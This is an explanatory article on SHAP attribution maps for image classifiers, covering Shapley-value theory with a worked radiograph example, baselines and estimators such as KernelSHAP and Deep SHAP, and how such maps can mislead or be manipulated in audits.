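# SHAP explanations of image classifiers: their use in auditing and how they can mislead

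## Image classifiers, Shapley values and audits

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a family of methods that divide a model's prediction among the parts of its input. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built it on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players who earned it together. For an image classifier, the parts are pixels, patches or larger regions. Each part receives an attribution, a number for how much it contributed to the classifier's score. Software usually displays these numbers as colours over the image, producing an attribution map.

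Auditors, who judge whether a classifier is fit for use, can use SHAP maps to check whether it gives the right answer for a bad reason. For example, a map with its strongest colour on a text marker in the corner of an X-ray appears to show that the classifier relied on the marker. How strong this evidence is depends on what the map's numbers mean and who made the map.

### Scores, accuracy and shortcuts

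An image classifier takes an image and returns a score for each label in a fixed set. *A View on Vulnerabilites*, a survey of attacks on explanation methods by Pachl, Langer and colleagues, describes the usual set-up, in which the scores are probabilities and the label with the highest score is the prediction. An attribution map explains one of these scores rather than the predicted label, and a score can change, for example from 0.9 to 0.6, while the label stays the same.

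Developers measure accuracy on a test set, which consists of images kept out of training. They normally make it by splitting one collection at random, so the training and test images come from the same distribution. Accuracy on this set shows whether a model has merely memorised its training images, but not whether it relies on a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not the evidence the classifier should use.

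In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small three-layer network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but dropped to random guessing once the researchers broke the link between shape and position, because it had learned the positions. At least three rules fitted the original images: the object's shape, its position, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Test images from the same source could not distinguish these rules. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, notes that an accidental correlation can have a coefficient of exactly one. In that case, accuracy doesn't show which rule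 the model uses.

The standard remedy is a second test set that differs systematically from the training data, for instance with the stars and moons in new places. But somebody has to suspect the cue before they can build that test. Collecting more data of the same kind does not help much, because shortcut opportunities persist even in very large datasets, as Geirhos and colleagues note. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists several possible shortcuts in chest X-rays, including laterality markings (the letters that show which side is which), chest drains and the site where the image was taken. It adds that networks also exploit cues that people cannot see. Researchers still know little about how a network implements a shortcut internally, and *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) treats this as an open question even though it considers shortcut learning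 in medical imaging well established.

So the appeal of attribution is that it might turn up a cue nobody thought to test for.

### The Shapley value

In an invented example, a classifier scores a radiograph for pneumonia. The radiograph has three regions: the lung, a text marker and an empty background. We can hide any region and score the image again. With nothing shown, the score is 0.1. With the lung alone it is 0.5, with the marker alone 0.7, and with both 0.9. Showing or hiding the background never changes the score.

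In game theory terms, the regions are players, and the value function $v$ gives the score when only some of them are present, so $v(\{\text{lung}\}) = 0.5$. The problem is how to split the rise from 0.1 to 0.9 among the regions. The lung adds 0.4 if it comes first but only 0.2 if the marker is already there, and there is no reason to prefer either figure as the lung's contribution.

In 1951, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed averaging each player's marginal contribution over every order in which the players could arrive. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) described the resulting value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". For the radiograph, there are six such orders.

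| Order of arrival | Lung adds | Marker adds | Background adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| lung, marker, background | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| lung, background, marker | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| background, lung, marker | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| marker, lung, background | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| marker, background, lung | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| background, marker, lung | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |

The attributions are 0.3, 0.5 and 0. They add up to 0.8, which is the full score minus the score with nothing shown.

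The general formula does the same averaging without listing the orders. For a set $N$ of $n$ players, the attribution of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is what $i$ adds to a group $S$ already present. The fraction in front is the share of all $n!$ orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. Those members can arrive in $|S|!$ ways, and the players after $i$ in $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways. With three players, the weights are 1/3 for the empty group, 1/6 for each single player and 1/3 for the pair. For the lung this gives $0.4/3 + 0.4/6 + 0.2/6 + 0.2/3 = 0.3$, as in the table.

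Three regions have only eight subsets, but each additional region doubles the number, so SHAP methods estimate the sum for real images. They also need a baseline to replace hidden regions, such as grey or blur.

### Why this average and not another

The case for the Shapley value rests on a short list of conditions, or axioms, that a fair division might have to meet.

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. In work on explanations this property usually goes by the name of completeness.
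- Symmetry: if two players add the same amount to every group that contains neither of them, they get the same attribution.
- Null player: a player that adds nothing to any group gets zero, as the background does here.
- Additivity: if one value function is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs. For a system that adds the scores of two networks, an auditor could explain each network separately and add the maps.

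Shapley himself listed three axioms. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* gives them in symbols, where the efficiency axiom includes the null-player condition.

Only the Shapley value meets all four conditions. Once the score with nothing shown is subtracted, any value function is a sum of simple games, each tied to one group $R$ and worth $c_R$ when all of $R$ is present and zero otherwise. In such a game, the players outside $R$ are null, so they get zero. The players inside are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, and efficiency makes each share $c_R/|R|$. By additivity, each player's total is the sum of its shares across the games. In the radiograph, the values of $c_R$ are 0.4 for the lung, 0.6 for the marker and −0.2 for the pair, since the two regions together raise the score by 0.8, not 1.0. The lung and marker each take half of the −0.2, so the lung gets 0.3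 and the marker 0.5.

Neyman (1989) showed in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* that, for this argument, it is enough to impose the axioms on games built by adding and subtracting the original game and its restrictions to fewer players. The axioms therefore need not hold for games unrelated to the classifier.

Additivity is still the least intuitive axiom, and Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, replaced it with strong monotonicity. This axiom requires that a player's share not fall if the player's marginal contribution to every group rises or stays the same from one game to another. Together with symmetry and efficiency, it again uniquely determines the Shapley value. The null-player condition follows from these three axioms, because a player that never adds anything has the same marginal contributions as in a game where every group is worth zero.

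Lundberg and Lee took over this version and restated it for machine learning. They consider explanations of the form

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i$$

where $M$ is the number of players, $z'_i$ is 1 if part $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent, and $\phi_0$ is the score with nothing known about the input. They ask for three properties. Local accuracy requires the sum to equal the model's output for the input in question, which is efficiency again. Missingness requires a part that is absent from the input to get zero. It is easy to confuse this with the null-player condition, but the background in the radiograph is present and merely has no effect, so missingness does not cover it. Consistency is Young's strong monotonicity, applied to two models instead of two games. Suppose that retraining raises the score for the lung alone from 0.5 to 0.6 and the full score from 0.9 to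 0.95, with the other two scores unchanged. The lung now adds 0.5 or 0.25 where it used to add 0.4 or 0.2, and its attribution rises from 0.3 to 0.375. An auditor who compares two versions of a classifier would want at least that much.

Lundberg and Lee's theorem states that the Shapley value is the only explanation of this form with all three properties, and they drop Young's symmetry condition as redundant. That looks too strong. Consider a method that always adds the regions in one fixed order (lung, marker, background) and does no averaging. It gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0. These attributions add up to 0.8, and absent parts get zero. Each attribution is a single marginal contribution, so it cannot fall when all of that region's marginal contributions rise. All three properties therefore hold, but the result is not the Shapley value. Symmetry rules this method out by requiring that attributions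 not depend on the order in which the regions are listed, so the theorem still needs that condition. This changes little in practice, because SHAP averages over orders anyway.

### What an auditor wants from the numbers

According to the attributions for the radiograph, the marker accounts for more of the score than the lung does. That is a reason for alarm, and it is the kind of finding auditors hope for, because it gives them evidence of a shortcut from a single image, with no special test set. They may also want reassurance from a map that no shortcut is at work, or an account of one decision for the patient it affects. For all three uses, the explanation must be accurate, meaning that it correctly reflects the reason for the output. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) quotes this standard of accuracy from the US standards institute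 NIST.

The most practical question is what will happen at a hospital that uses no markers. The attributions do not answer this directly, so the plain score for the image without its marker is more useful, if the auditor can get it. Hiding the marker in the full image lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.5, a loss of 0.4. The marker's attribution is instead 0.5, the average of that loss and the 0.6 that the marker adds when it is revealed before the lung.

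### What an auditor can get at

Casper and colleagues sort auditors' access into levels. With black-box access, an auditor can submit inputs and see the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor has full access to the system, including its weights, internal activations and gradients (the rates at which the score changes with each input). Grey-box access is anything in between. They call access to background material, such as training data, source code and documentation, outside-the-box access.

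In principle, an auditor can compute Shapley values from a classifier's outputs alone, because the formula needs only scores for images with some regions hidden. The auditor must be able to submit these altered images and see scores rather than just labels. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, because the answers are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system behaves in practice. This assumes that the developer passes on the real answers. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,500 small classifiers and simulated developers who sometimes answer a query with the model's response to a different input. They then trained detectors to spot the false answers and scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a false answer as more suspicious than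 an honest one.

A detector that saw only the predicted label scored about 0.50, no better than chance, however large the researchers made it and however many queries they allowed. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first hidden layer 0.05. These classifiers took five numbers as input, not images, so the exact figures will not carry over to image classifiers. The basic difficulty probably will, because a label alone has no visible link to the input that produced it. When the task was instead to estimate how far a classifier's average predictions differ between two groups of people, Goyal and colleagues found that more queries and a larger detector mattered more than deeper access.

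An auditor is in a weaker position when the developer computes the explanations and hands them over with the predictions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) analysed this case mathematically in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*. They treat an explanation as a simple rule together with a region around the input where the rule is supposed to match the classifier. The auditor receives a random sample of inputs, with a prediction and an explanation for each, and estimates how often the rules fail. To check a rule, the auditor needs several sampled inputs inside its region. In high-dimensional data such as images, these regions are often so small that they rarely contain a second sampled input, so the auditor would need an impractically large sample. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg note that their proof does not apply to SHAP, because a Shapley value comes with no clear region or local rule.

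That leaves even less for an auditor of SHAP maps to check. Given the score and the baseline score, an auditor can verify that a supplied map satisfies completeness. But a developer could swap the two values in the radiograph example, reporting 0.5 for the lung and 0.3 for the marker, and the sum would still be 0.8. To expose the swap, the auditor has to query the classifier with the marker hidden, and an auditor who can do that doesn't need the developer's map. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) reach much the same view of testing explanations in general. They argue that one can at best test whether an explanation is consistent with the decision, and that it is usually better to test the decisions directly.

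With access to the full model, an auditor can choose the SHAP method and the baseline, run the computation without the developer's help, and compare the map with what happens inside the network. Access to the training data may be even more useful. If nearly all the pneumonia images carry the marker and nearly all the healthy ones lack it, a simple count shows, without a SHAP map, that the classifier could use the marker as a shortcut. Companies resist giving this much access because they fear exposing trade secrets and private data. Casper and colleagues propose safeguards such as secure rooms on the developer's premises, or remote interfaces that run an auditor's tests without releasing the weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) ties access to the confidence an audit can claim. Its "limited assurance" level takes a few weeks and mostly uses queries, while "moderate assurance" takes months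 and includes partial access to the internals. The paper is aimed at the largest AI developers, but the principle would also suit a hospital's classifier.

### Maps that mislead and maps that someone has manipulated

An attribution map can be wrong about a classifier even when everyone involved is honest. Suppose the auditor hides the marker in a radiograph under a grey rectangle, and the classifier responds to the rectangle just as it does to the marker. The score is then 0.7 with the lung hidden and 0.9 with it visible, whether or not the marker is hidden. The marker therefore gets a Shapley value of 0 and the lung gets 0.2. The arithmetic is correct and all the axioms hold, but an auditor who relied on the map would clear a classifier that depends heavily on the marker. Maps can also mislead by chance. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that explanations may differ between runs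 on the same data and model.

Readers can also introduce errors when they interpret an explanation. In *Explainability Pitfalls*, Ehsan and Riedl (2021) describe an experiment in which people watched three robots that behaved identically but gave different explanations. One robot displayed only unlabelled numbers, which were its estimates of how good each possible action was. Participants with and without a background in AI placed unwarranted trust in the numbers. Those with the background rated this robot the hardest to understand but also more intelligent. Ehsan and Riedl call such unintended effects pitfalls and distinguish them from "dark patterns", which are designed to deceive. The experiment did not involve images, but an attribution map also displays numbers that look precise.

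A manipulated explanation is one that someone has deliberately changed while the classifier's predictions stay nearly the same. Pachl and colleagues group the attacks by what the attacker alters: the image, with changes too small for a person to notice; the classifier, which an attacker can retrain to predict as before but produce different explanation maps; or the explanation method itself.

Whether an auditor needs to worry about this depends on whether the people who provide an explanation and the people who receive it want the same thing. Bordt and colleagues call the setting cooperative when they do, as when engineers debug their own model, and adversarial when their interests conflict, as between a bank and an applicant who contests a refusal. They count medical diagnosis as cooperative "to a degree", though a company that needs a certificate for its product has a reason to prefer a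 clean map. Their technical argument concerns tables of personal data, not images, but a provider of SHAP maps can also choose, from several defensible settings, the one with the most convenient result without falsifying anything. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) shares the concern, and in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025) it calls the secure and reliable use of explanation methods in assessment procedures questionable.

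Recomputing the map with a different baseline would probably expose the error with the grey rectangle, since nobody is trying to hide it. But a developer who has retrained a classifier to produce harmless-looking maps may have prepared for several baselines, so the auditor then has to test the classifier in a way the developer did not expect.

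## How SHAP is computed for an image

Computing a SHAP map requires choosing which parts of the image are the players, which baseline replaces the hidden parts, and how to estimate the Shapley values, which take too much computation to calculate exactly. The players and the baseline define the Shapley values, while the estimator determines how closely the map approximates them. SHAP software has defaults for much of this, so a map can depend on settings that its user never considered.

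### Players

The smallest possible players are single pixels. A 224 × 224 image, a common input size, has 50,176 of them, so calculating their SHAP values takes a great deal of computation. A single pixel also carries little evidence, because hiding it usually leaves the score almost unchanged.

Using pixels as features also makes it hard for an auditor to summarise many maps. In *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, Lin and Fukuyama (2026) trained a decision tree, an XGBoost model (which adds up many decision trees) and a convolutional network (which looks for local patterns, such as edges, anywhere in the image). The training data were 20,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels. The classifiers' accuracies on 5,000 test images were 0.80, 0.96 and 0.98. For each pixel, Lin and Fukuyama then averaged the size of its SHAP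 values over many images. The most useful pixels were different for each classifier, and for XGBoost and the convolutional network the averages were nearly equal across pixels.

Lin and Fukuyama attribute this to variation in handwriting. Strokes distinguish the digits, but the same stroke falls on different pixels in different images. Their comparison uses averages, so it does not show that the map of any single digit is wrong, and the three classifiers may really have relied on different pixels. But it suggests that averaging maps pixel by pixel will reveal only a shortcut that stays in one place, such as a marker always in the same corner.

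Using larger players reduces the computation needed. Superpixels are groups of neighbouring pixels, usually of similar colour, produced by a segmentation algorithm. About 50 of them can cover an image. Their borders are fixed before the classifier scores anything, so if one superpixel contains both the text marker and part of the shoulder, the map cannot separate the two. For vision transformers, a newer type of network, patches are the natural choice because these networks already divide the image into a grid. There are typically 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, and their borders do not depend on what the image shows.

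Other methods divide the image into two regions, divide each of these into two smaller ones, and so on. They replace the Shapley value with the Owen value, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977. It averages only over orders in which the members of each region arrive consecutively, at every level of the hierarchy. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six players in the groups {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5} and {6}. The Shapley value of player 1 depends on what it adds to each of the 32 possible combinations of other players. Its Owen value depends on only eight of these, because players 3, 4 and 5 are either all present or all absent.

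This shortcut makes the attributions depend on where the borders fall. Suppose a text marker has three letters, and the score rises by 0.6 as soon as any one of them is visible. Each letter then has a Shapley value of 0.2. If a border runs through the marker, with two letters on the left and one on the right, each side comes first in half of the permitted orders and is then credited with the whole 0.6, so each side gets 0.3. The two letters on the left get 0.15 each, while the one on the right gets 0.3 and looks twice as important as either of them, although the classifier treats all three identically.

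Finally, the players can be shapes. *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) uses connected bright or dark structures, which may be nested, and labels each with a size and a geometric type such as "circle" or "elongated".

### Baselines

Most classifiers need a value for every pixel, so software cannot simply leave a region out. Lundberg and Lee define the score for a group $S$ of visible parts as an average over all images $z$ that agree with the visible parts. They then simplify this definition in two steps:

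$$v(S) = E\bigl[f(z) \mid z_S\bigr] \;\approx\; E_{z_{\bar S}}\bigl[f(z_S, z_{\bar S})\bigr] \;\approx\; f\bigl(z_S, E[z_{\bar S}]\bigr)$$

Here $f$ is the classifier's score, $z_S$ is the visible parts of the image, and $z_{\bar S}$ is the hidden parts. The expression on the left requires filling in the hidden parts so that they fit the visible ones. For example, if the left lung is visible, the right lung should come from a similar patient. A generative model can produce such fills, but someone has to train it, and its mistakes affect the attributions. It may also redraw the text marker if the rest of the image suggests that a marker belongs there.

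The middle expression assumes that the parts of an image are independent, so that pieces of other images can replace the hidden parts. A child's left lung may then appear next to an adult's right lung. Each group of visible parts also needs several fills, and the classifier has to score every one. The expression on the right uses a single fill, the average image. This is correct if the classifier is also linear, meaning that its score is a weighted sum of pixel values, but neural networks are not linear. A fixed colour or a blur, like the average image, needs only one score per group.

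If hidden parts of an image are replaced with a fixed baseline colour, any part that already has that colour looks the same whether it is visible or hidden. Its attribution is therefore zero, however much the classifier relies on it. For example, if the baseline is white, white letters treated as separate players receive no attribution.

Blur can fail in a different way. In the radiograph example, the lung had an attribution of 0.3 and the marker 0.5. Suppose the fill used there removed each region completely, and an auditor now repeats the computation with a blur. The blur leaves a smudge of the marker that the classifier still responds to. It also smooths the lung until it looks healthy, so the score with only the marker visible falls from 0.7 to 0.5.

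| Visible regions | Score with complete removal | Score with blur |
|---|---|---|
| Neither lung nor marker | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Lung only | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Marker only | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Lung and marker | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Attribution of the lung** | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| **Attribution of the marker** | 0.5 | 0.1 |

With the blur, the lung adds 0.4 and the marker adds 0.1, whichever comes first. The ranking has reversed, although the image and the classifier are the same. Both columns satisfy completeness, with attributions that add up to 0.5 for the blur and 0.8 for the other baseline. An auditor who saw only the second map would probably conclude that the classifier relies on the lung. The one warning sign is the score of 0.4 with both regions hidden, which suggests that the blur leaves some of the evidence in place. Auditors should therefore ask for the baseline score and look at the fully hidden image.

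Even a fill that removes all the evidence can distort the score, because the classifier was probably never trained on images with grey holes. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) measured this effect in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* by removing random patches from images and comparing the predictions with those for the full image. They tried several ways of removing patches, such as setting them to zero or replacing them with random patches from the dataset. Most methods worked well when less than a quarter of the patches were missing, but beyond that the predictions of ordinary classifiers diverged from the originals.

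The Shapley formula gives equal total weight to every number of visible patches, so about three quarters of the weight falls on images with more than a quarter of the patches hidden. Some of what a SHAP map shows may therefore be the classifier's reaction to the masked areas themselves.

Covert and colleagues reduced the problem by further training a copy of the classifier on images with random patches hidden, so that it would match the original's predictions for the full images. A vision transformer combines information from different patches using attention weights, so they hid a patch by setting its weights to zero, which is called attention masking. In the ideal case, the copy's score for a partly hidden image is exactly the average in Lundberg and Lee's original definition, and no generative model is needed. Filling the patches with zeros worked about as well, as long as the copy had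 been trained on such images. A drawback for audits is that the scores now come from the copy. If the copy differs from the classifier that the hospital uses, the map may describe the copy correctly but not the hospital's classifier.

Prabhakaran and colleagues used two common tests to compare six fixed baselines for their own method on photographs and satellite images. The insertion test starts from the baseline image, reveals the players from most to least important and averages the score over these steps, so a good map should give a high average. The deletion test hides the players in the same order, so a good map should give a low average.

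| Baseline | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour of the image | 0.882 | 0.252 |
| Mid-grey | 0.875 | 0.244 |
| Random noise | 0.852 | 0.197 |
| White | 0.839 | 0.186 |
| Blur | 0.822 | 0.192 |
| Black | 0.786 | 0.337 |

They call their method highly robust to the choice of baseline. This seems too strong, since the deletion result for the black baseline is almost twice that for the white one. They attribute the poor results for black mainly to unrealistic masked images in the satellite data. No baseline is best on both tests, so the tests do not identify a correct one either.

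### Exact values and sampling

The players and baseline determine the Shapley values, but computing them exactly is rarely possible. The formula gives a nonzero weight to the score of every group of players, so without further assumptions about the classifier, any of these scores could change the result. Each of the $M$ players is either visible or hidden, so there are $2^M$ groups. For 50 superpixels, that is about $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ groups, which would take a computer scoring 1,000 images a second about 36,000 years. For 196 patches, it is about $10^{59}$ groups.

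Permutation sampling avoids this by drawing random orderings of the players. For each ordering, the software starts from the baseline image, reveals the players one at a time and records how much each adds to the score. A player's attribution is estimated as its average contribution over many orderings. One ordering takes $M + 1$ scores and provides a marginal contribution for every player. These contributions always add up to the full score minus the baseline score, so completeness holds even after a single ordering, when the individual attributions may still be very inaccurate.

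This method makes no assumption about the classifier and needs only its scores, but it is slow. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many orders. In the original radiograph example, the marker adds 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability, and the standard error after 100 orders is 0.01. With 196 patches, 100 orders require almost 20,000 scores. An older version that Lundberg and Lee describe samples separately for each player, so it needs more scores than it would if it reused them across players.

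Lundberg and Lee's own method, KernelSHAP, turns the problem into a regression. It looks for the attributions $\phi_i$ with which the additive formula $\phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z'_i$ best predicts the scores of partly hidden images. The fit minimises the squared errors, and an image with $s$ of the $M$ players visible gets the weight

$$\pi(s) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\, s\, (M-s)}$$

Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, the best fit gives the Shapley values. The weight is infinite when no player or every player is visible, so the formula must match the baseline score and the full score exactly. In the radiograph, the other six groups each have a weight of 1/3, and the best fit is again 0.3 for the lung, 0.5 for the marker and 0 for the background. The formula does not match every score. For the lung alone, it predicts 0.4, but the actual score is 0.5.

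With more players, the weights become very uneven. With 196 patches, an image with one visible patch has a weight of 1/196, and one with half the patches visible has a weight of about $3.5 \times 10^{-60}$. There are vastly more images with half the patches visible, but together they carry only 2% as much weight as the 196 images with a single visible patch. KernelSHAP therefore concentrates on images almost empty or almost complete.

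A regression over all groups still needs $2^M$ scores, so the software usually fits the regression to a sample of them. In tests on two decision trees, one with 10 features and one with 100, Lundberg and Lee found that KernelSHAP needed fewer scores than the older sampling method for similar accuracy. Like permutation sampling, KernelSHAP works with black-box access. It still needs many scores for images. Covert and colleagues found that, with 196 patches, it took more than 100,000 scores for one image before the estimates settled. A smaller sample can produce a map that changes noticeably when someone runs the software again, so an auditor should ask how many scores went into a KernelSHAP map.

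### Deep SHAP and GradientSHAP

With white-box access, software can save time by using the network's internal operations. Deep SHAP, also from the 2017 paper, treats the network as a chain of simple operations. For each operation, it compares the output with the baseline output and divides the difference among the inputs. It then calculates the ratio of each input's share to that input's change from the baseline, and multiplies these ratios backwards from the score to the pixels, as in the chain rule of calculus. An earlier method, DeepLIFT, did the same with hand-chosen rules. Lundberg and Lee replaced these rules with the Shapley values of each operation, which are easy to compute for common operations. For example, if an operation returns the largest of the inputs 5, 4 and 0, and the baseline for all three is 0, their Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0.

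Deep SHAP's combined result only approximates the Shapley values, even though each step is exact. Consider a network with the output $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, the inputs $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, and a baseline of 0 for both. The output is 0 with neither input, 1 with $x_1$ alone, 0 with $x_2$ alone and 2 with both, so the Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5. Deep SHAP instead divides the output in proportion to what each input adds to the sum inside the brackets, which is 2 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$. This gives 1.33 and 0.67. Both pairs add up to 2, so a completeness check would not reveal the difference. The approximation assumes that the inputs are independent and that the network is close to linear. It takes only about one forward and one backward pass through the network for each baseline image.

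GradientSHAP, also called expected gradients, uses the classifier's gradients. The software picks a random baseline image $x'$ from a background set, blends it with the input $x$ in a random proportion $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and computes the gradient for the blend. The attribution of pixel $i$ is the average

$$\phi_i = E_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

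This method requires a classifier with usable gradients. It also divides the score differently from the Shapley value, because all pixels move from the baseline to the input together rather than being added one at a time. For the toy network, it gives the same 1.33 and 0.67 as Deep SHAP. The blended images look like double exposures and are no more realistic than images with holes. Completeness holds for the exact average but only approximately for a small sample, and the version in the SHAP software that Rashid and colleagues tested draws 20 samples by default.

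In their 2017 paper, Lundberg and Lee tested some of these ideas on images, in an experiment that is now mainly of historical interest. Using a small convolutional network trained on MNIST, they tried to turn an 8 into a 3 by erasing pixels. KernelSHAP, LIME (an earlier regression method with weights chosen by rule of thumb) and two versions of DeepLIFT each chose 20% of the pixels to erase. KernelSHAP and LIME used 50,000 samples each. Lundberg and Lee measured how far the odds moved from 8 towards 3 over 20 random images, and concluded that estimates closer to the Shapley values worked better. Twenty images is a small sample, and MNIST is an easy case because its digits are light strokes on a black background. An erased stroke matches the background and the masked image is still a plausible digit, whereas there is no such natural baseline for hiding part of a lung.

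### The partition explainer and learned explainers

The partition explainer in the SHAP software needs only the classifier's scores. It computes Owen values on a grid by cutting the image in half along its longer side, then repeatedly cutting the pieces in the same way. Rashid and colleagues show that the number of scores needed roughly quadruples with each level of cuts, from 2 for one level to 10 for two and 42 for three. A 224 × 224 image would need 16 levels and almost three billion scores to get down to single pixels.

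The user therefore limits the number of scores, and the software keeps splitting the region with the largest attribution until it reaches that limit. Rashid and colleagues tested limits of 100, 500 and 1,000. The software then spreads each remaining region's attribution evenly over its pixels, so a large block of one colour may only mean that the splitting stopped there. A more serious problem arises when a region contains a marker that raises the score and something else that lowers it by the same amount. The region's total is near zero, so the software may never split it, and the marker may never appear on the map.

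All of these estimators start from scratch for every image. Covert and colleagues instead trained a second vision transformer, an explainer, to produce the attributions for all 196 patches in one step, a method they call ViT Shapley. Each training example pairs an image with a random group of its patches. Training compares the score that the further-trained copy of the classifier gives for that group with the sum of the explainer's attributions for those patches. The groups appear with the same relative weights as in KernelSHAP, so the explainer learns to solve KernelSHAP's regression for all images at once, without needing correct Shapley values to train on. A final adjustment makes its attributions satisfy completeness.

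Covert and colleagues also proved a limit on the average error. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the explainer's training loss, $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the loss that exact Shapley values would have, and $d$ is the number of patches, then

$$E\,\lVert \hat\phi - \phi \rVert \le \sqrt{2H_{d-1}(\mathcal{L} - \mathcal{L}^*)}$$

where $H_{d-1} = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{d-1}$, which is about 5.9 for 196 patches. The result justifies the training method, because a loss close to the optimum guarantees a small error. It is less useful as a certificate for an auditor. Nobody knows $\mathcal{L}^*$ in practice, and the limit concerns the average over many images, so the error for one unusual radiograph could be much larger.

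Training ViT Shapley took about 19 hours for ImageNette, a set of everyday photographs in ten classes, and 60 hours for MURA, a set of bone and joint radiographs labelled normal or abnormal. Each explanation then took a single pass through the explainer and was about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 120,000 scores. On MURA, ViT Shapley scored 0.307 for deletion, where lower is better, compared with 0.537 for the next best method and 0.847 for a random order. Its lead was smaller for insertion, where higher is better, at 0.971 against 0.957. Covert and colleagues ran these tests on the same copy of the classifier that supplied the training scores, so the results are weak evidence of how the original classifier behaves on partly hidden images. The method makes sense for a hospital that needs thousands of maps from one classifier, but an auditor with a few dozen images and a new classifier would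 probably do better with KernelSHAP.

### ShapBPT, O-Shap and MorphoSHAP

Three methods from 2026 try to improve SHAP maps by choosing better players. ShapBPT, from Rashid and colleagues, keeps the budget and splitting rule of the partition explainer but replaces its grid with regions that follow the image. It starts from single pixels and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the lowest value of

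$$\text{colour range}^2 \times \text{area} \times \sqrt{\text{perimeter}}$$

computed for the merged region. This favours small, compact regions of even colour. Colour matters most: without it, the best overlap between the map and the object in the image fell by 24%, compared with 4% without the perimeter.

Rashid and colleagues tested ShapBPT in seven experiments that included photographs, faces and defective hazelnuts. Averaged over these experiments, it did better than the grid and the other methods on insertion, deletion and two measures of overlap with the object. The overlap measures are a doubtful guide for audits. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, an accurate map should highlight the water and will therefore get a poor overlap score. Rashid and colleagues acknowledge this problem and avoid it in one experiment, where they replaced the neural network with an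 artificial model whose score is the fraction of the object's pixels that are visible. A correct map of that model must highlight the object. ShapBPT did better than the grid there at every budget, which is good evidence that it locates objects more efficiently when the model's score depends on them. It is less clear that it has the same advantage when the model relies on a faint or scattered shortcut that does not follow the colour borders.

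*Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (Zhou, Xiao and Weng, 2026) also computes Owen values on nested regions, but uses the classifier to form them. An edge detector first divides the image into small segments. The software shows the classifier each segment alone, with an average colour everywhere else, and records the score. It then merges neighbouring segments with similar scores, and repeats this until the whole image is one region, usually after four or five levels. The aim is for a region containing a recognisable dog's face to count as "dog" by itself.

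The theory behind O-Shap has gaps. Zhou and colleagues reject the ordinary null-player axiom for images because, they argue, each pixel in a region may have no effect individually while the region as a whole matters. But if no pixel ever changes the score, whichever other pixels are visible, then revealing the region one pixel at a time never changes it either, so the region has no effect. The pixels they have in mind are redundant only when their neighbours are visible, like the three letters of the marker, and the Shapley value already gives such pixels a positive share. Their proof that merging keeps the regions consistent assumes that a merged region's score is the average of its parts' scores, which need not be true for a neural network. The merging also relies on images in which only one segment is visible, and the classifier's scores are least trustworthy on such images.

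In their benchmark on photographs, which used a standard convolutional network, ResNet-50, O-Shap had the best overlap with the object's outline, scoring 0.338 against 0.278 for ordinary SHAP. It agreed less well than ordinary SHAP with a box drawn around the object, scoring 0.471 against 0.615. It took 2.5 seconds per image, compared with 3.7 for ordinary SHAP. None of these figures measures whether the map identifies what the classifier used.

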